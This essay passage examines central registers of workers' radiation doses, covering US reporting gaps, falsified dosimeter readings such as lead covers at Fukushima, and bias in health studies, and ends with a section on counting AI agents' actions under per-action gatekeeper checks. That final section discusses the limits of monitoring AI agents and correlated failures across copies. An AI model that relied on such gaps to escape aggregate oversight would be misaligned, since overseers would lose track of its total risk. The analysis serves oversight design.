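Only five of these categories supply data, because the NRC has never licensed a high-level repository and states license all the low-level disposal sites now operating. Hospitals, universities and the firms that lower radioactive sources into oil wells are not on the list.

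In December 1968 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, started the list with four categories of workplace that had the greatest potential for significant doses. Its first stated purpose for the reports was to identify people monitored by more than one organisation. A list of high-dose workplaces only partly serves that purpose, because modest doses at several unlisted workplaces can also add up to more than the limit.

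### Why state licences matter

Federal law allows the NRC to hand over the licensing of most radioactive material to states that ask for it, known as Agreement States. The NRC keeps control of reactors, fuel plants and spent fuel stores in every state, so the register covers those workplaces nationwide. For radiographers and makers of radioactive products, it covers only the firms that the NRC still licenses.

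Each NRC rule has a compatibility category, which determines how closely Agreement States must copy it. They must adopt basic radiation protection standards almost word for word, but they don't have to adopt the rule on annual dose reports, which is in category D. A state therefore doesn't have to collect dose figures centrally.

If a radiography firm's licence moves from the NRC to a state, the firm no longer has to report to the NRC, so the register's coverage can shrink without any change to the reporting rule. In 2014, states had issued 87.5 per cent of the country's material licences (about 19,600 of 22,400). The NRC's *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses* (2026) put their share at 89 per cent in March 2026 (14,916 of 16,740). Nuclear News' *Connecticut signs agreement with NRC for handling of nuclear material* (2025) reported that Connecticut became the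 40th Agreement State in September 2025 and took over 104 licences. According to the NRC, Indiana asked in January 2026 to take over another 213, which would bring the states' share to about 90 per cent.

The register probably contains far more than 11 per cent of the country's occupational dose, because licences cover very different numbers of workers. One licence may cover a firm with two employees and a soil density gauge, while a reactor may monitor more than a thousand people. In 2011, reactors supplied 94 per cent of the individual records that reached the register. Nobody can calculate the register's share of the total dose without the missing reports.

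The gap is most serious for radiographers. Those at the 62 firms that reported for 2011 had an average measurable dose of 0.73 rem, the highest of any category. Their collective dose had risen since 2010, but the NRC couldn't tell whether the national total had risen too, because most radiography firms hold state licences.

Between 1997 and 2010, 312 state-licensed organisations, less than 2 per cent of the total, voluntarily reported to the NRC. They had monitored 40,622 workers, of whom 78 per cent had a measurable dose, compared with 44 per cent at reactors in 2011. The higher figure is a poor guide to state-licensed workplaces in general, because the 312 organisations chose to report and may have come mainly from high-dose trades such as radiography.

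### Firms that should have reported and didn't

The NRC's staff also checked whether the firms required to report doses were doing so. They compared a list of active NRC licences from July 2013 with the list of licensees that had reported doses for 2011.

| Type of licensee | Share that reported for 2011 |
|---|---|
| Radiographers at fixed locations | 100% |
| Radiographers at temporary job sites | 71% |
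| Makers and distributors with the broadest type of licence | 40% |
| Nuclear pharmacies | 25% |
| Other makers and distributors | 3% |

The percentages for makers and distributors are based on small numbers. Only 15 of these licensees reported, 12 of them nuclear pharmacies. If those 12 were 25 per cent of all nuclear pharmacies, there were about 48 in total. The same calculation for the other two groups brings the total to roughly 86 licensees, of which about one in six reported.

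The comparison may be a little unfair to the firms, because a company first licensed in 2012 would be on the 2013 list but had nothing to report for 2011. That could account for a few of the missing reports, but probably not most of them.

Some licensees told the NRC they hadn't reported because no worker had received more than 10 per cent of the annual limit, or because their workers' doses fell below the threshold for reporting. There was no such threshold, and a firm in one of the seven categories had to report the dose of every worker the law required it to monitor, however small the dose.

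The mistake is understandable, because two nearby rules do have thresholds. One requires a licensee to send a worker an annual dose report only if the dose exceeds 0.1 rem or the worker asks for it. The other requires monitoring only if a worker is likely to receive more than 0.5 rem, which is 10 per cent of the limit, or will enter an area with high radiation levels. But the licensee has to judge whether a worker meets the monitoring threshold before the worker receives any dose that year, and keep a record of that judgement. Suppose two pharmacies each have a technician who receives 0.3 rem. One documented in January that the technician was unlikely to exceed 0.5 rem, so it does not have to report the dose. The other made no such assessment, monitored the technician as the rules required and looked at the results in December, so it does have to report the dose.

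Some of the missing pharmacies may therefore have had no duty to report. The NRC's comparison doesn't distinguish them from pharmacies that broke the rule, so the 25 per cent figure is best read as the share of pharmacies in the register, not the share that obeyed the law.

The current rule, in the eCFR, also lets licensees include doses for people they monitored voluntarily. One firm's report may therefore include its low-dose staff while a similar firm's leaves them out, which would make the first firm's average dose look lower. Some licensees wrongly believed that a reporting threshold applied for 2011, and the NRC's July 2026 proposal would introduce one.

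### Two years when everyone reported

The NRC tried to close this gap in May 1975, when it proposed that every organisation with a specific NRC licence, including hospitals and universities, should report its workers' doses. It sent the proposal to all of them and received 36 comments. Most supported the idea and suggested improvements, while the opposition came mainly from medical licensees.

Their first objection was that extra paperwork would raise the cost of health care. In August 1976, the NRC tested this by asking all its specific licensees to voluntarily send in their 1975 data and report how much time and money the work took. The median was 2.75 minutes and $0.65 per monitored person. At that rate, a hospital with 200 badge wearers would have spent about nine hours and $130 a year.

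These figures probably understate the burden somewhat, because organisations with tidy records were more likely to volunteer and a median doesn't show how long the job took the slowest few. But even at ten times the median, the cost would have been $6.50 per person, which could hardly have affected the price of health care.

The medical licensees had better arguments about what the reports would achieve. They said that their staff's doses were already as low as reasonably achievable and that the data might have theoretical but no practical value. This is largely right for a nurse who works at one hospital. The hospital already has the nurse's total, and a copy in a federal database would not change it. The reports also came too late to prevent an overexposure in the same year, and they still do.

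The commenters also argued that existing reports of overexposures were enough, or that only licensees with repeated overexposures should have to send annual reports. Either approach would direct attention to badly run workplaces with little extra reporting. But if someone received 3 rem at each of two well-run hospitals, neither hospital would have an overexposure to report. The NRC would therefore not ask either for its annual data, and the total of 6 rem would go unnoticed.

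Another objection was that a hospital badge measures radiation from X-ray machines, which the NRC doesn't regulate, as well as from the radioactive material it does regulate, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. This makes it hard for the NRC to judge how safely people use the material it licenses, but it doesn't matter for adding up a worker's dose, which should include both. The last objection, that badge readings are inherently inaccurate, applies equally to reactors and radiographers, whose reports the NRC was already using.

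In September 1978, the NRC made universal reporting compulsory for doses received in 1978 and 1979. It wanted the data to assess risks, follow trends and judge how well its licensees protected their staff. It planned to decide afterwards whether to continue. In a series of amendments in the early 1980s, it dropped the universal requirement and increased the number of reporting categories from four to seven. The 2014 paper gives no reason for the change.

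Two years of complete data could have shown whether hospital doses were low. If they were, a survey every ten years or so might have been enough to follow the trend, at a fraction of the cost of annual reports. But occasional surveys can't keep a running total of a person's dose, because they miss the years in between.

### The attempt that ended in 2016

In December 2012, the NRC's commissioners told their staff to improve the reporting of workers' doses by both NRC and state licensees. The 2014 paper set out the options: pursuing the firms that already had to report, requiring more categories of licensee to report (all at once or gradually), or making the reporting rule binding on Agreement States.

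The NRC gave the example of a physician who works in Washington, DC, in Alexandria, Virginia, and in Bethesda, Maryland. The three places are a short drive apart, but each has a different regulator, because the NRC licenses material in Washington while Virginia and Maryland run their own programmes. No regulator could check the physician's combined dose.

It would take two changes to require reporting of the physician's doses, because hospitals are not on the list and states don't have to apply it. The table shows who would have to report after each change.

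| Change | Radiography firm with a state licence | Hospital with an NRC licence | Hospital with a state licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter enforcement only | No | No | No |
| Add hospitals to the list | No | Yes | No |
| Make the list binding on states | Yes | No | No |
| Both of these rule changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two changes together would still leave some people out. According to the NRC's *Agreement States*, states regulate several sources of radiation that have never been under the NRC's authority. A dental practice with an X-ray machine but no radioactive material has no material licence, so a rule for licensees would not cover it.

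None of these changes happened. The consultation covered reporting together with a much larger and more contentious plan to align the NRC's dose calculations with newer international recommendations. It drew more than 90 individual letters and almost 3,000 form letters, and most comments opposed changing the rules. The staff then listed the whole project as work the agency could drop, and the commissioners agreed in April 2016.

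The NRC announced the decision in a notice, NRC (2016), that mentions the 2012 instruction on dose reporting. It ended all its planned revisions to the radiation protection rules, including the plan to widen the reporting rule. The reasons in the notice are general or concern the international recommendations. Commenters said that existing rules already protected workers and that changing them would be expensive and improve safety little. The notice doesn't quote anyone objecting to the cost of reporting doses, and it doesn't discuss the 2011 comparison. The proposal to widen reporting seems to have failed because it was attached to a larger one. The NRC could still have pursued the missing pharmacies, because enforcing the existing duty needed no new rule.

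In Canada and Switzerland, the laboratories that read hospital badges send the results to the register, so hospitals don't have to write an annual report. An American version would need agreements with the companies that supply badges, a legal duty for them to report, and enough personal details to match a doctor's badges from different hospitals. But it would remove most of the paperwork that the hospitals complained about in 1975.

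### Registers that employers may choose to join

Australia's register is open to every industry that monitors its workers, from mining and aviation to veterinary practice. ARPANSA, the agency that runs it, ultimately aims to include every exposed worker in the country, but it has to invite employers to take part. An employer registers online, signs a service agreement and uploads a spreadsheet of doses, all free of charge. ARPANSA's software rejects incorrectly formatted files, but the agency doesn't check the dose calculations.

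Employers who join the register can use it to meet their duty to keep dose records. They also receive statistics for their industry and an alert if a worker exceeds a limit. ARPANSA plans to let state and territory regulators see the data for the organisations they license. Conscientious employers may welcome this, but it gives those with high doses or untidy records a reason not to join. If many of them stay out, the register's averages will make Australian workplaces look safer than they are.

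Voluntary membership also makes a blank entry hard to interpret. Suppose a miner receives 3 mSv a year until 2023 and then moves to a hospital that hasn't joined. The register shows nothing after 2023, as it would if the miner had retired. An employer who sees the record in 2027 could read the blank years as years without dose. Switzerland's codes for complete, reliable, unreliable and unknown histories would prevent this misreading, though they wouldn't recover the missing doses.

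A central copy also protects workers whose employers go out of business. ARPANSA promises to keep records after a worker retires or an employer stops monitoring. In the United States, a reactor worker's annual doses stay in the federal register even if the company closes. If a state-licensed radiography firm closes, its own files may be the only record of its workers' doses. A radiographer who develops cancer 20 years later and claims compensation would then have to get those records from whoever took over the firm's papers.

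In 2007, the NRC gave an assurance that old records would still exist if anyone needed them. For workers outside the register, that assurance becomes less reliable with every firm that closes.

Some countries have no central register at all, particularly in Africa and in Asia and the Pacific, according to the IAEA's *Radiation Dose Records Centralized with New Tool*. In 2024, the agency released online registry software that any member state can use. China's National Institute for Radiological Protection developed it with the IAEA. The software stores personal, employment and dose data for each worker, supports several methods of calculating dose and can exchange data with other systems. A scientist at the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Commission who tested the software expected it to help as the country's nuclear power programme brings in more workers who need monitoring.

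The IAEA's software saves a small country the expense of designing a database and makes its figures easier to compare with those of other countries. It can't make a hospital monitor its staff or a laboratory send in the results. The United States has had a working database since 1969, and the largest gaps in its data come from the rules about who must report. A country that adopts the software would do well to settle its own reporting rules at the same time.

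### What missing doses do to health studies

Registers also supply data for research on low doses of radiation. The largest British example, described in the UK Health Security Agency's *National registry for radiation workers*, began in 1976 and holds details of more than 270,000 people. It is a health study, and the agency doesn't release personal data from it for other purposes, so a site can't use it to check a new worker's earlier dose.

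The study links each worker's doses to national records of cancers and deaths. Its founders wanted to know whether the risks seen in Japanese atomic bomb survivors, who received their dose in seconds, also apply to people who receive small doses over many years. The results so far show that the risk of some cancers rises slightly with dose, and the estimates are consistent with those behind international safety standards. About 1 per cent of workers opt out.

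Most radiation workers in the early British nuclear industry had a single employer. More now have several, either at the sites themselves or through contractors. The agency's guidance for employers, *NRRW* (2026), warns that missing doses would bias the study's risk estimates.

The direction of the bias depends on which doses are missing. In the simplest case, every worker's record contains the same fraction f of the true dose. The cancers are all counted but the dose is too small, so radiation looks more harmful than it is:

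$$\text{estimated risk per sievert} = \frac{\text{true risk per sievert}}{f}$$

If the register is missing a fifth of every worker's dose, the recorded fraction f is 0.8, and a true risk of 5 per cent per sievert appears as 6.25 per cent per sievert.

Workers who change employers are likely to have more of their dose missing from the central register than workers who stay. Suppose 10,000 workers spend their careers at one site and receive 20 mSv each, while another 10,000 move between sites and receive 100 mSv each. At 5 per cent per sievert, radiation causes 10 extra cancer deaths among those who stay and 50 among those who move. The table shows what researchers would conclude if the records were complete for those who stay but missing some of the dose for those who move.

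| Movers' recorded dose | Recorded difference from stayers | Apparent risk per sievert |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mSv (complete) | 80 mSv | 5% |
| 50 mSv | 30 mSv | 13% |
| 20 mSv | none | cannot be calculated |
| 10 mSv | −10 mSv | −40% |

In the last row, the group with the lower recorded dose has more cancers, so radiation seems to protect people. The example leaves out chance, which in groups of this size could easily hide a difference of 40 deaths. A real study needs many more people and compares many levels of dose, but the same errors can distort it.

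Losing whole files has the opposite effect if researchers treat the missing dose as zero. Suppose a study covers 10,000 workers with no dose and 10,000 with 100 mSv each, and the records of 1,000 exposed workers are lost when their employer closes. Those 1,000 count as unexposed, and their extra cancers raise the rate in the comparison group. This lowers the estimated risk from 5 to about 4.5 per cent per sievert.

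Researchers therefore can't correct for missing doses by adjusting every estimate in the same direction. They can leave out workers with doubtful dose histories and see whether the result changes, but only if the register identifies those workers. They can also compare workers who stayed with one employer to those who changed employers.

Leaving out a whole occupation distorts the estimate less. The British study has no health-care workers, so it can't measure their doses or cancers directly, but their absence doesn't distort the figures for nuclear workers. The problem is people who have done both kinds of work. A technician who spent ten years in a hospital before joining a power station may be in the study with only the power station's dose.

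Larger studies pool records from several countries, as INWORKS does for nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Pooling reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't restore missing doses. If the true risk of cancer rose in a straight line with dose, and every worker's record omitted the same fraction of the dose, the estimated risk would still rise in a straight line, only more steeply. A straight line is therefore no evidence that the records are complete. The agreement between the British estimates and those from other populations is better evidence, since losing half of everyone's dose would have doubled the British estimates. This agreement can't rule out smaller losses, because estimates of risk at low doses are too uncertain to reveal an error of 10 or 20 per cent.

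## Doses that are recorded falsely

A register can receive every reading on time and still hold the wrong total if a worker's badge didn't receive the same dose as the worker. Sometimes this happens by accident. The IAEA's *Lessons learned from accidents in industrial radiography* (1998) describes an assistant who plugged in the wrong cable and switched on an X-ray tube beside another team of two radiographers. They had their backs to the tube, so their bodies shielded the badges on their chests. The badges recorded 39 and 18 mSv, but a reconstruction put the doses at 600 and 160 mSv.

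Other false readings are deliberate. A worker who reaches the dose limit has to stop radiation work until the next period begins, and may have no other job. The contractor loses someone it has trained, often in the middle of a shutdown. A low reading suits both of them, so neither has much reason to tell anyone that it is false. Any harm to the worker's health may not appear for years.

People also hide single accidents. According to the IAEA, a radiographer took off his dosimeter after an equipment failure in 1990 because he thought he might have received a dose and wanted to conceal it. Investigators later estimated his dose at about 70 mSv. He was also the radiation protection officer, so he was responsible for catching this kind of concealment.

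### A radiographer with a hundredth of his dose on record

William Neilson became an industrial radiographer in Scotland in 1974 and spent most of his career checking welds at the Grangemouth oil refinery. He died of leukaemia and other effects of radiation in June 1992, aged 61. His badges had recorded about 100 mSv over his working life, an average of about 6 mSv a year over the 16 years to 1990. That is close to the average for American radiographers today and far below the British limit at the time of 50 mSv a year.

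His body contained evidence of a much larger dose. In *Death of a classified worker probably caused by overexposure to gamma radiation*, Lloyd, Edwards and colleagues (1994) examined the chromosomes in his blood cells and the traces of radiation in his tooth enamel and bone. They concluded that he had probably received at least 10 gray, averaged over the whole body, in repeated exposures over several years. The gray measures the energy absorbed per kilogram. For gamma rays over the whole body, 10 gray corresponds to an effective dose of 10,000 mSv, a hundred times the recorded figure. The Independent's *Worker killed by record dose of radiation* reported a dose of nearly 15 gray from the tooth alone, but a tooth shows the dose to the jaw, which can differ from the body's average.

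Wilkie reports in *I don't want my husband's death to be for nothing* that the first sign of Neilson's injury was a sore finger in 1984. It healed, and he didn't see a dermatologist until 1988, when a consultant diagnosed skin damage from radiation. His widow told Wilkie that his employer neither moved him to other work nor ordered an immediate blood test. Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, began to investigate only after surgeons amputated the finger early in 1990. So for about two years, a doctor's diagnosis contradicted the dose record and nobody with the power to act followed it up.

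The investigators never found out how he received the dose. The IAEA reports one hypothesis, that he cut radioactive capsules out of their holders with a hacksaw. It also infers that he can't have worn his dosimeter properly. This is very likely right, because a badge on his trousers could hardly have failed to record 99 per cent of a whole-body dose unless something shielded it. But nobody knows whether he took it off to protect his job, from habit, or because someone told him to.

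The low record had consequences after his death. A Scottish court inquiry couldn't establish where or when he was exposed. The regulator took no enforcement action because it had no evidence that anyone had broken the rules, and his employer paid his widow nothing.

### Lead covers at Fukushima

After the March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), at first used the reading from one electronic dosimeter for a whole group of workers. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Future actions based on experiences such as exposure dose control* says this could have missed some exposure, because highly radioactive waste was scattered about. On 31 March the ministry told TEPCO to give every worker a dosimeter. By mid-November TEPCO had 4,100 for the plant, so a shortage doesn't explain the false dose records that followed.

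A construction firm called Build-Up had a subcontract to insulate the hoses of a water treatment system near the damaged reactors. Asahi Shimbun's *TEPCO subcontractor used lead to fake dosimeter readings at Fukushima plant* reconstructed the events from workers' accounts. On 30 November 2011 the foreman brought out a sheet of lead and had crew members cut and hammer it into covers for the front, sides and bottom of their dosimeters. The next day he told them to fit the covers in the firm's vehicle after they collected their dosimeters from TEPCO, and not to let anyone see.

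Three men refused, and the foreman sent them back to their lodgings. They confronted him the following night, and one of them recorded the conversation. "You can no longer make a living when the dose runs out," the foreman told them. He said he had faked his own readings before. The three left the job the next day.

The case became public in July 2012, more than seven months later, after the newspaper obtained the recording. Build-Up's president at first said that nine people had worked with covered dosimeters. TEPCO's *Results of investigation on inappropriate APD usage during restoration work* (2012) found that five of the nine on site had used the covers, and only on that day.

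A test showed that the covers cut the readings by about 30 per cent, as Asahi Shimbun's *Lead shields masked radiation readings up to 30%* reported. The foreman had claimed that they made hardly any difference, but the test result agrees with the physics. The lead was 3 mm thick. If most of the radiation came from caesium-137, a major contaminant at the site, the fraction of gamma rays that passes straight through is:

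$$e^{-1.25 \times 0.3} \approx 0.69$$

where 1.25 per centimetre is roughly how strongly lead absorbs those rays. A true dose of 2 mSv would then appear as about 1.4 mSv. TEPCO and its main contractor corrected the records of the five workers.

TEPCO also asked its own employees and contractors' team leaders whether they knew of similar cases, and nobody reported one. That is weak evidence that there were none, because in this case the person in charge had given the order. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Survey on actual practices of radiation dose control* (2012) also found no other deliberate case, but it did find incorrect dose data, shared dosimeters, and alarms set too high.

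The chain of employers made it harder to tell who was responsible for the crew. TEPCO had hired its affiliate Tokyo Energy and Systems, which had hired Build-Up, which used another firm, Access Aomori. Tada (2012) reported that the labour ministry planned to order eight companies to end an illegal arrangement for supplying workers. To get their next job, workers at the bottom of such a chain depend on the person who gives them orders.

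### Hospital badges that nobody wears

In hospitals, dose records may be false without anyone planning to falsify them. A doctor who guides a needle or a thin tube by watching an X-ray screen stands close to the patient, whose body scatters radiation around the room. If the doctor's badge stays in a drawer, it picks up the same background radiation as the control badge, so the laboratory subtracts one reading from the other and gets a dose of zero. If the doctor wears the badge for a quarter of the procedures, the record will show about a quarter of the dose.

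Registers can't show how often this happens, because an unworn badge gives the same reading as one worn by a doctor who wasn't exposed. In the survey of British orthopaedic surgeons, who also use X-rays to guide operations, most had no access to a dosimeter, and those who did may not have worn it.

The Health and Safety Executive's *Occupational exposure to ionising radiation 1990-1996* (1998), which analyses Britain's central index of doses, acknowledges that some recorded doses are too low because people work without their dosimeters. It says inspectors rarely find this. But inspectors visit only occasionally, and workers can put their dosimeters on when an inspector arrives.

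A low record can also lead to less monitoring. Suppose a doctor receives 8 mSv a year but wears the badge only a quarter of the time, so the record shows 2 mSv. European rules require closer monitoring of workers who may receive more than 6 mSv a year, but the hospital would see no reason to include this doctor. If the recorded dose fell below 1 mSv, a British hospital might stop issuing the badge.

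Past dose readings are a poor guide to current doses when the work changes. Orr's *United-Kingdom health service trust prosecuted by health and safety executive* describes a hospital trust where consultants used to leave the room during biopsies while the X-rays were on. In 2009 the trust bought a scanner that could produce continuous images during the procedure, and in 2011 it appointed a new radiologist whose duties included biopsies. The regulator later prosecuted the trust because he had received too much radiation. In a department used to low readings, a zero from a doctor in his position might not have seemed odd.

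### How false readings come to light

Many workers carry an electronic dosimeter as well as a badge, so a site can compare the two readings. After lead covers were found on workers' dosimeters, TEPCO said it would make this comparison. The ministry told it to record the badge reading normally, but to use the electronic reading if that was somewhat higher. Under this rule, anyone who wants a lower dose on file has to falsify both readings.

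Small differences between dosimeter readings are normal, however. In British tests between 1992 and 1996, 95 per cent of results from approved laboratories were within 20 per cent of the true dose. Suppose a Fukushima worker received 10 mSv in a month, including 2 mSv while the electronic dosimeter was under lead and the badge was uncovered. The badge would read 10 mSv and the electronic total would be 9.4 mSv, a gap of 6 per cent that would attract no attention. If the worker had used the cover all month, the electronic total would be 7 mSv, and someone might ask why it was so far below the badge reading.

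Another check compares the readings of people who did the same job. Four of the nine workers at Fukushima had no covers, so comparing the readings could have shown that the other five were too low, if all nine had spent similar times in similar places. Workers told the Asahi Shimbun that the foreman probably wanted everyone to use the covers so that the readings wouldn't vary widely.

Supervisors can also look for recorded doses of zero in jobs where that is implausible. A zero alone is weak evidence of false recording, since 20 to 30 per cent of people in Britain's central index had a recorded dose of zero in any year from 1990 to 1996. Some had done no radiation work, and others had received less than the 0.1 mSv that a badge could measure. A hospital would need to compare the readings with a list of procedures. It should query a zero for a doctor who had performed 300 X-ray-guided procedures.

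None of these checks works if everyone falsifies every reading in the same way. A blood test can still give an estimate of the dose, because it doesn't depend on the badge. Radiation can break two chromosomes in a cell, and the cell may join the pieces wrongly to form a dicentric, a chromosome with two centres. Laboratories count dicentrics under a microscope and convert the number into a dose. Cells with dicentrics die off over time, so for older exposures laboratories count translocations, which last much longer. In a translocation, chromosomes have swapped pieces.

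Counting dicentric chromosomes in blood cells can't reliably detect a whole-body dose below about 100 mSv. An unexposed person has roughly one dicentric per 1,000 cells, and 100 mSv adds perhaps two to four more per 1,000. A laboratory that examines 500 cells would therefore expect about two instead of none or one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tests on tooth enamel have a similar limit, about 100 milligray according to *Electron spin resonance (ESR) dose measurement in bone of Hiroshima A-bomb victim*. A worker could exceed an annual limit of 20 mSv several years in a row before either test showed it.

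Above that level, blood tests have revealed large errors. *Acute radiation syndrome in a non-destructive testing worker* describes a South Korean radiographer whose badge showed 120 mSv for December 2016. The national system flagged the reading, and a chromosome test then put his dose at 1,191 mSv. The blood test also reflects exposure from earlier months, so the two figures cover different periods, but the man was already ill. *Retrospective biodosimetry using translocation frequency in a stable cell* reports tests on 32 Korean radiography workers, 20 of whom had estimated doses of at least 500 milligray, which corresponds to 25 years at 20 mSv a year.

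The test can also show that a worker did not receive a recorded dose. RELIR's *Unusually high recorded doses* describes a British radiographer whose badge recorded 3.4 sieverts, enough to endanger his life. His blood indicated less than 0.1 sieverts, so most of the recorded dose had reached only the badge.

| Check | British radiographer | Fukushima crew | Hospital doctor without a badge |
|---|---|---|---|
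| Electronic dosimeter against badge | A large gap if he wore only one of them; nothing if he removed both | About 6 per cent over the month in the example, too small to notice | A large gap if the doctor wore only one; nothing if neither |
| Comparison within the crew | Probably little, since his recorded average was ordinary for the trade | Five low readings beside four normal ones | A low reading beside colleagues who wore theirs |
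| Zeros in high-dose jobs | Perhaps some suspicious months, though his career total wasn't zero | Nothing, because the covers let most of the radiation through | The clearest sign, if someone compares readings with procedures |
| Chromosomes in blood | A very large dose, possibly years before 1990 | Nothing, because one day's hidden dose was too small | Usually nothing, unless the total passed about 100 mSv |

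Blood testing was the only check likely to reveal Neilson's dose, but workers are tested only when there is a reason to do so. Public Health England received just 73 referrals for such tests between 2006 and 2015, 45 of them involving industrial uses of radiation. A doctor's diagnosis of radiation damage should be enough to prompt a test, regardless of the dose recorded by the worker's badge.

### Whether stricter totals lead people to hide doses

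The Fukushima foreman's explanation supports the view that limits encourage cheating. He also supervised jobs at other nuclear plants, and said he couldn't let the crew use up their whole dose limit at this one. Adding up doses across sites does create a motive to falsify them, because without it the crew could have started afresh at the next plant and he would have had less reason to hide anything.

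It is harder to show that a stricter limit leads to more false records. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan investigates alleged cover-up at nuclear plant* reports that the government more than doubled the emergency limit after the accident and lowered it again in December 2011. The crew used the covers on December 1. Some contractors may have known that the change was coming, but the foreman talked about the much older ordinary limit of 50 mSv a year.

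Even if a stricter limit leads people to cheat, their true doses may still fall. Suppose a person keeps working until their recorded dose reaches the limit L, and the record contains only a fraction f of the true dose. The true dose is then L/f.

| Share of the dose that is recorded | True dose under a 50 mSv limit | True dose under a 20 mSv limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 mSv | 20 mSv |
| 70%, as with the lead covers | 71 mSv | 29 mSv |
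| 1%, as with Neilson | 5,000 mSv | 2,000 mSv |

If every worker were honest under the 50 mSv limit and every worker covered their badge with lead under the 20 mSv limit, the highest actual dose would still fall from 50 to 29 mSv. The stricter limit would raise the highest dose only if workers hid more than 60 per cent of their exposure. They could do that by leaving the badge in a locker, but not by covering it with a few millimetres of lead. A regulator that lowers the limit therefore needs, above all, to make sure that workers wear their badges.

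The other two cases are weaker evidence about the effect of limits. Neilson's true dose would have exceeded any limit in use, and his recorded dose was too low for the choice between a limit of 20 and 50 mSv a year to make much difference. Hospital doctors may leave their badges off because they forget or find them a nuisance. A proper test would compare the gap between badge and electronic dosimeter readings before and after a country lowered its limit, at sites where the work stayed the same.

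### Removing the reason to cheat

One way to discourage false records is to protect the income of workers who reach the dose limit. Workers who expect another job at similar pay have much less reason to accept a lead cover over their dosimeter. In October 2012 the Japanese ministry reported that workers at Fukushima who reached the limit were moving smoothly to ordinary construction work. It also told TEPCO and its contractors to rotate people between high-dose and low-dose jobs.

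If the contractor has to support a worker who can no longer enter the plant, it has even more reason to keep the recorded dose low, so the plant's owner or an industry fund could pay instead. Offering the worker another job is safer than paid leave, which could tempt someone to expose a badge on purpose.

Penalties need similar care. TEPCO barred participants from radiation work at its sites and suspended similar contracts with the main contractor. These penalties give contractors a reason to supervise their crews, but a worker who complied under pressure may now lose their livelihood by admitting it. The Fukushima case came to light because men who had refused the covers were willing to talk, and they had already lost the work. TEPCO has promised an anonymous questionnaire and a consultation service, which address this risk to workers who come forward if workers trust them.

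The other remedy is to have someone other than the employer measure the dose. This stops an employer from changing a laboratory's result, but it wouldn't have prevented either of the worst cases here. British rules from 1985 already required an approved laboratory to assess the doses of workers like Neilson, and at Fukushima the dosimeters came from TEPCO. In both cases the problem arose after the dosimeter was issued and before it was returned, while the worker was out of sight.

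To address that interval, TEPCO later announced surprise inspections, checks by sight and touch that each person was wearing a dosimeter, and protective suits with a transparent chest panel for high-dose work.

A site can also discourage missing readings by recording a dose in their place. When a British worker's badge was lost or damaged and nobody could estimate the dose, the laboratory entered a notional dose, which was the annual limit scaled to the time the badge covered. With a limit of 50 mSv, a missing month added about 4.2 mSv. This made losing a badge a poor way to hide a dose, but a worker could still leave the badge in a drawer and return it on time without adding anything to the record. Notional doses also made up nearly 16 per cent of the collective dose in the central index for 1996, and the regulator had to replace them with estimates before it could study trends.

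## What would count as one AI system

Each worker has one body and, in many countries, one identification number. The staff of a dose registry may put a reading in the wrong file, but they never have to decide what counts as one worker. An AI system can run as thousands of copies at once, and its developer can replace it with a new version overnight, so anyone who wants to add up its actions must first decide which actions belong in the same total.

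What counts as one AI system matters most for AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as running code or making purchases. Each running copy of a model is an instance. The operator is the company or person that deploys the system. A platform is a service that the system runs on or acts on, such as a cloud provider or a payment site.

In September 2026, OpenAI launched consumer agents called Dots, and Meta launched one called Muse. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up a Muse agent in the first six weeks. A quarter of them use it every day, most often for shopping, and the average purchase is over $200.

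Dots can also shop, but the user has to approve every purchase, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. The user then acts as a gatekeeper, a checker that approves or refuses each proposed action before the system carries it out. Nobody could check every action by hand for an agent that takes thousands a day, so software would have to make most of the decisions.

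### Why approving each action doesn't settle the total

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists three requirements for a rigorous check: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against both and produces a guarantee, which may be a proof that the system will always meet the specification or only an upper limit on the probability of harm. A gatekeeper could apply the same kind of check to one action at a time.

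The actions a gatekeeper approves will probably still carry some risk. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program that behaves in a given dangerous way and let every other program through. A gatekeeper that refused everything would be safe, but nobody would use it. The proof concerns programs in general, so a gatekeeper that only approves payments to a short list of shops has an easier task.

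Suppose a gatekeeper approves only actions with a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm in n actions is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

where p is the chance for each action. For 10,000 actions this comes to about 9.5 per cent. If 20 operators take 500 of these actions each, every operator has a risk of only about 0.5 per cent. Each could reasonably accept that, and none of them would know about the 9.5 per cent unless someone added up the actions.

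| Actions | Chance of at least one harm if p is 1 in 100,000 | Chance if p is really 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (one operator) | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 (all 20 operators) | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The last column shows how much depends on the gatekeeper's estimate. To confirm by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that p is below 1 in 100,000, someone would need to observe about 300,000 consecutive actions without a serious harm, which is 30 times as many as the 20 operators take between them.

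The formula also assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Copies of the same model have the same flaws, so they may well fail together. In the extreme case, either all 10,000 actions cause harm or none does. The chance of any harm is then only 1 in 100,000, but there would be 10,000 harms at once. The average number of harms is 0.1 whether the failures are independent or linked. However the actions are connected, the chance of at least one harm can't be higher than the sum of the individual risks, which is 10 per cent, but that sum doesn't show how much harm could happen at once.

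As with radiation doses under the linear no-threshold model, each action adds the same risk whatever came before it. After 9,999 harmless actions, the next one still has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm. A cap on the number of actions would therefore limit how much risk people accept in a given period, as a dose limit does. It wouldn't mark a point at which actions become dangerous.

The comparison with radiation is weaker for past risks. A worker's old doses may still cause cancer decades later, but the outcome of most purchases an AI system makes is clear within a few weeks. A total for purchases could therefore reset every month or so. A total for software changes would need to cover a longer period, because faulty code can go unnoticed for years.

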